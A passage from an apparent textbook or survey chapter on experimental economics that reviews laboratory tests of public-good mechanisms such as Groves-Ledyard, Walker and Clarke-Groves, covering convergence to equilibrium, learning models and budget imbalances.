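Chen and Gazzale (2004), in *When Does Learning in Games Generate Convergence to Nash Equilibria*, count Smith's experiments among those in which play did not seem to converge. This is compatible with Maskin and Sjostrom's reading, because uninformed players could reach equilibrium more often than informed ones and still not reach it reliably.

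### Low and high penalties

Chen and Plott ran the full Groves-Ledyard mechanism with four groups of five students at the California Institute of Technology. Each group played 25 paid rounds with the penalty g at 1 and about as many with g at 100. Two groups started with the low penalty and two with the high one. Players had private payoff tables, and their messages were whole numbers from −2 to 6. After each round they saw the total of the others' messages and how much those messages varied. The unit cost, the efficient amount and the equilibrium messages at the low penalty were the same as in the park example.

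| | g = 1 | g = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Messages equal to the player's equilibrium message | 38% | 80% |
| Best replies to the last round | 40% | 80% |
| Best replies to the average of all earlier rounds | 52% | 81% |
| Rounds with the efficient amount | 28% | 47% |
| Efficiency | 91% | 98% |

A player choosing at random would send the equilibrium message 11% of the time, so even under the low penalty players did better than chance. With these payoffs, if players replied only to the last round when g is 1, each overshoot would be about 40% larger than the one before, until they hit the limits on messages. If they replied to the average of the last two rounds, their messages would settle down. The players' longer memory may explain why they did not do worse under the low penalty.

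The 80% at the high penalty is limited evidence that players made best replies. When g is 100, every player's equilibrium message rounds to 1, and a best reply is almost the same as the average of the others' messages, so a player who copied that average would appear to be making best replies. Because messages had to be whole numbers, everyone sending 0 or everyone sending 2 would also have been an equilibrium. Still, all 20 players sent 1 more often than any other message, which would be a coincidence if they were only copying.

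Yan Chen and Fang-Fang Tang then compared the Groves-Ledyard mechanism with one Mark Walker published in 1981. They ran 100 rounds with seven groups for each version. Walker's mechanism looks better in theory because it gives Lindahl allocations and always balances the budget. The amount provided is again the sum of the messages. Each player's price per unit is an equal share of the cost plus the difference between two other players' messages.

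In the park example, neighbours cannot affect their own price under Walker's rules, so each sends whatever number would bring the park to the size they want at that price. Adding up the five replies gives

next y = 25 − 4y.

A park of 5.1 units is followed by one of 4.6, then 6.6, then −1.4. Healy (2005), in *Learning Dynamics for Mechanism Design*, shows that with n players and benefits of this general form, the gap from the equilibrium size grows by a factor of n − 1 each round, whatever the players' preferences. Chen and Tang's groups did best with the high-penalty Groves-Ledyard mechanism, next best with the low-penalty version and worst with Walker's mechanism.

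### Around the threshold for strategic complements

These experiments compared penalties of very different sizes, so they could not show whether messages have to be strategic complements for people to converge. Chen and Gazzale tested this with a mechanism for two players, one of whom produces something that harms the other. Both players name a price from 0 to 40 at the same time. The producer then decides how much to make. For each unit, the producer pays the price the victim named, and the victim receives the price the producer named. Each also pays a penalty proportional to the square of the difference between the two prices. In equilibrium, both name 16 and the producer makes the efficient amount.

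The victim's penalty rate, β, changes the players' best responses but not the equilibrium. Prices are strategic complements when β is at least 20. When β is exactly 20, naming a price of 16 is a dominant strategy for the victim, much as the neighbours have dominant messages in the park example when g is 5.

The players were 324 students at the University of Michigan, who each played 60 rounds with a new random partner every time. They knew both payoff functions, so this experiment is about how players learn what others will do when they already know each other's preferences. The table covers the last 20 rounds, with the producer's penalty rate fixed at 20.

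| β | Producers naming 16 | Victims naming 16 | Producers naming 15 to 17 | Victims naming 15 to 17 | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3% | 6.2% | 29.8% | 30.2% | 82.5% |
| 18 | 13.3% | 19.8% | 45.6% | 60.6% | 94.1% |
| 20 | 24.5% | 27.5% | 47.8% | 57.8% | 90.3% |
| 40 | 21.7% | 32.1% | 44.2% | 65.0% | 95.7% |

Play was much closer to equilibrium at 18 than at 0, but Chen and Gazzale found no significant further improvement in convergence at 20 or 40. A designer therefore doesn't need to reach the threshold exactly. This fits the park example, where adjustment converges at penalties well below the level that makes messages strategic complements.

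Players who always chose the best reply to the last round's prices would reach equilibrium at all four values of β, including 0. But when β is 0, a victim who expects a price 2 above equilibrium does best to name a price 1 below equilibrium, so prices swing back and forth on the way. Naming a price one unit off also costs the victim less when β is 0, about 0.9 cents compared with 1.4 cents when β is 20. Convergence in theory is therefore a poor guide to how close people will get to equilibrium in 60 rounds.

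The penalties probably did not work simply by encouraging players to match each other's prices. Nearly half of all players named 20 in the first round, and prices later moved towards 16. Chen and Gazzale also found that victims matched more often when matching cost them less, and that the penalty rate had no further significant effect on matching once they allowed for that cost.

Play was still improving in some versions when the experiment ended. Chen and Gazzale fitted a learning model to the data and used it to simulate 500 rounds. By round 500, about 83% of simulated victims named a price from 15 to 17 when β was 20, compared with 57% when it was 0. The gap persisted in the simulation, but this is a projection from 60 rounds of human play and depends on the model.

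### How players seem to learn

Healy compared five mechanisms using the same payoffs. Each of 20 groups of five students used one mechanism for 50 rounds. Players knew that everyone's benefits had the same general form but did not know the others' numbers. They could use a calculator to try out hypothetical messages before choosing one.

Healy assumed that players give a best reply to the average of the last k rounds and looked for the k that best fitted their messages. Among values from one to ten, five fitted best. A memory of one round fitted clearly worse, while most longer memories fitted about as well as five.

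This model predicted fairly well which groups would settle. With the Groves-Ledyard mechanism and a penalty of 100, high enough to make messages strategic complements, messages quickly came close to equilibrium. They also came close when each player paid for their own contribution, but that equilibrium provides 1 unit, well below the efficient amount of about 4.8. Messages did not reliably converge when players split the cost equally or used Walker's mechanism. In those two cases, the model usually predicted messages better than the Nash equilibrium did.

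Even under the successful mechanisms, play came close to equilibrium without fully settling there. Only one of the 20 groups sent the same combination of messages in each of the last ten rounds.

The groups stayed together throughout, so players had time to steer one another. The success of a model that assumes short-sighted players suggests that steering was not the main influence on play, but Healy did not test for it directly. The model's errors were not randomly scattered around zero for 16 of the 20 player roles outside the Clarke-Groves mechanism. This pattern could come from slow adjustment, steering or something else.

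Players may not be forecasting what others will do. Chen and Tang found that models in which people repeat choices that have paid well fitted their data better than one in which people forecast others' messages and respond to the forecast. Chen and Gazzale compared three learning models, and the most successful was also based on past earnings. In it, a player keeps a running estimate of what each price earns, updates it after using that price or a similar one, and usually chooses the price with the highest estimate, with some random variation. All three models predicted play better than the equilibrium did.

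Jasmina Arifovic and John Ledyard simulated the Groves-Ledyard mechanism with genetic algorithms, in which messages that would have done well become more common and random changes introduce new ones. They varied the penalty and compared the simulations with experimental data. Chen and Gazzale describe the results as consistent with their own.

These models make different assumptions about how players think, and the data do not clearly show which is right. But the models tend to favour the same mechanisms, which matters more to a designer. The adjustment argument requires that players stop only where their messages are best replies, and they could get there without calculating a best reply in every round.

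### Lies that cost nothing

Healy's fifth mechanism was a version of the Clarke-Groves mechanism, in which telling the truth is a dominant strategy. Players reported two numbers describing their benefit from the public good. Only 54% of reports were fully truthful, rising to 59% in the last ten rounds. The five players in a group never all told the truth in the same round, over 200 rounds of group play.

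Even so, this mechanism gave the most efficient results of the five, because most of the lies were harmless. Suppose a player's benefit from y units is 44y − 4y², and the others' reports lead to 5 units if this player is honest. One more unit is then worth 44 − 8 × 5 = 4 to the player. If the player instead reports 54y − 5y², one more unit still appears to be worth 54 − 10 × 5 = 4, so neither the amount nor the player's payment changes. The false reports with this property form a line, and half of the untruthful reports lay within 1.3 degrees of the line that Healy's model predicted.

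In the last 12 rounds, 94% of the groups' combinations of reports were approximate equilibria, meaning that no player could gain 5 francs (the experiment's currency) or more by changing their report. Players typically earned more than 300 francs per round. The equilibria that groups reached were usually not the truthful one. Healy warns that the efficiency ranking may depend on the experiment's payoffs, under which the mechanism's fees unavoidably wasted less than 1% in the truthful equilibrium.

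Earlier experiments on similar mechanisms support the same conclusion. Healy reports that when Greg Attiyeh, Robert Franciosi and Mark Isaac asked people to state their values for a yes-or-no project, only 10% of the statements were truthful. Toshiji Kawagoe and Toru Mori raised the figure to 47% by giving players a payoff table. Timothy Cason and colleagues found that about half of the pairs in their experiment told the truth about a yes-or-no project. When they used a mechanism in which any lie lowered the liar's payoff, 81% did.

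Healy's players kept sending dominated messages as long as doing so did no harm. This is a problem for mechanisms that rely on players never sending such messages, as Jackson's theory and undominated Nash equilibrium both assume. Cabrales predicted that players would drift in this way, and this drift is one reason to prefer mechanisms with strict equilibria.

Antonio Cabrales, Gary Charness and Luis Corchón tested a canonical mechanism in 2003. Cabrales and Serrano report that the desired outcome occurred 80% of the time in a version similar to the one in their own theory. Results were much poorer when the mechanism could not punish needless dissent with a worse outcome, as their theory would suggest. The figure is not comparable with Chen and Plott's 80%, which counts equilibrium messages, because a canonical mechanism can choose the right outcome even when the messages are not an equilibrium.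 Cabrales and Serrano call the result encouraging but say more research is needed on whether people can understand such mechanisms.

### What players lose before they settle

Even if a mechanism's equilibrium is good for everyone, the rounds before play reaches it may not be. In equilibrium, Walker's mechanism leaves nobody worse off than they would be without the public good. But in 38 of Healy's 50 rounds, the average total payoff was not significantly higher than it would have been without the public good, and in four rounds it was significantly lower.

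*Out-of-equilibrium performance of three Lindahl mechanisms* (Van Essen, Lazzati and Walker, 2012) compared Walker's mechanism with Taesung Kim's from 1993 and Yan Chen's from 2002. All three give Lindahl allocations in equilibrium. For each mechanism, nine groups of three students at the University of Arizona played 40 rounds, knowing only their own payoffs. The efficient amount of the public good was 9 units, which would give a group a surplus of 243 after paying for the good. The table shows averages for the last ten rounds.

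| | Chen | Kim | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of requests from equilibrium | 1.5 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| Distance of the amount provided from 9 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| Surplus from the public good | 189 | 186 | 100 |
| Players worse off than with no public good | 43% | 6% | 28% |
| Size of the budget surplus or deficit | 947 | 43 | 0 |

Chen's mechanism, which has strategic complements, brought requests closest to equilibrium, but its budget imbalance was about five times the surplus it created. Someone outside the group would have to cover a deficit of that size, while the players themselves would pay for a budget surplus.

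Small errors are enough to cause such imbalances. In both Kim's and Chen's mechanisms, players request an addition to the public good and predict the total. Their taxes depend on the others' requests and predictions, and they pay for their own wrong predictions. Chen's version makes taxes far more sensitive to the others' messages and charges players for the others' wrong predictions too.

If one player requests one unit too many and everyone else sends their equilibrium messages, the group gets 10 units and the surplus falls only from 243 to 240. The 10 units cost 120. Under Kim's rules, the taxes fall 18.5 short of this cost. Under Chen's rules, they fall 394.5 short, so the players receive money overall instead of paying.

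Van Essen and colleagues ran further sessions of Chen's mechanism with its settings reduced to the lowest whole numbers that still gave strategic complements. The imbalances were somewhat smaller but still exceeded 243, the largest possible surplus, in 68% of cases, and the groups ended further from equilibrium. Chen and Gazzale found a milder version of the same trade-off. Raising β from 20 to 40 did not significantly improve convergence, but it increased the budget surplus that the mechanism took from the players.

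The Groves-Ledyard mechanism avoids this cost because its budget balances in every round. But unlike Lindahl mechanisms, it can leave some people worse off even in equilibrium. In the experiment, Kim's mechanism came closest to combining the two advantages, although its taxes still differed from the Lindahl taxes by an average of 30 per player.

Play had not fully settled under any of the three mechanisms after 40 rounds. Requests under Chen's and Kim's rules moved closer to equilibrium during most of the experiment, but Van Essen and colleagues detected no further improvement in the last ten rounds. They could not tell how close the players would eventually get to equilibrium.

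A town that sets its parks budget once a year would take forty years to play forty rounds. Adjustment is also unusually easy in the laboratory, because the experimenter keeps everyone's payoffs fixed. Van Essen and colleagues point out that a change in preferences or costs moves the equilibrium, and the players may then spend a considerable time away from it again. If such changes are frequent, the losses during adjustment could matter more than the quality of the equilibrium.

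The groups in the public-good experiments with repeated paid rounds were also small, usually three or five people. Chen and Plott fixed the group size at five and wrote that the technology was inadequate for studying much larger economies. Their results therefore leave open Muench and Walker's objection about very large groups. Some of the payoffs were quite flat even with two players. In Chen and Gazzale's experiment, with β at 20, a producer whose price was one unit away from equilibrium lost half a cent.
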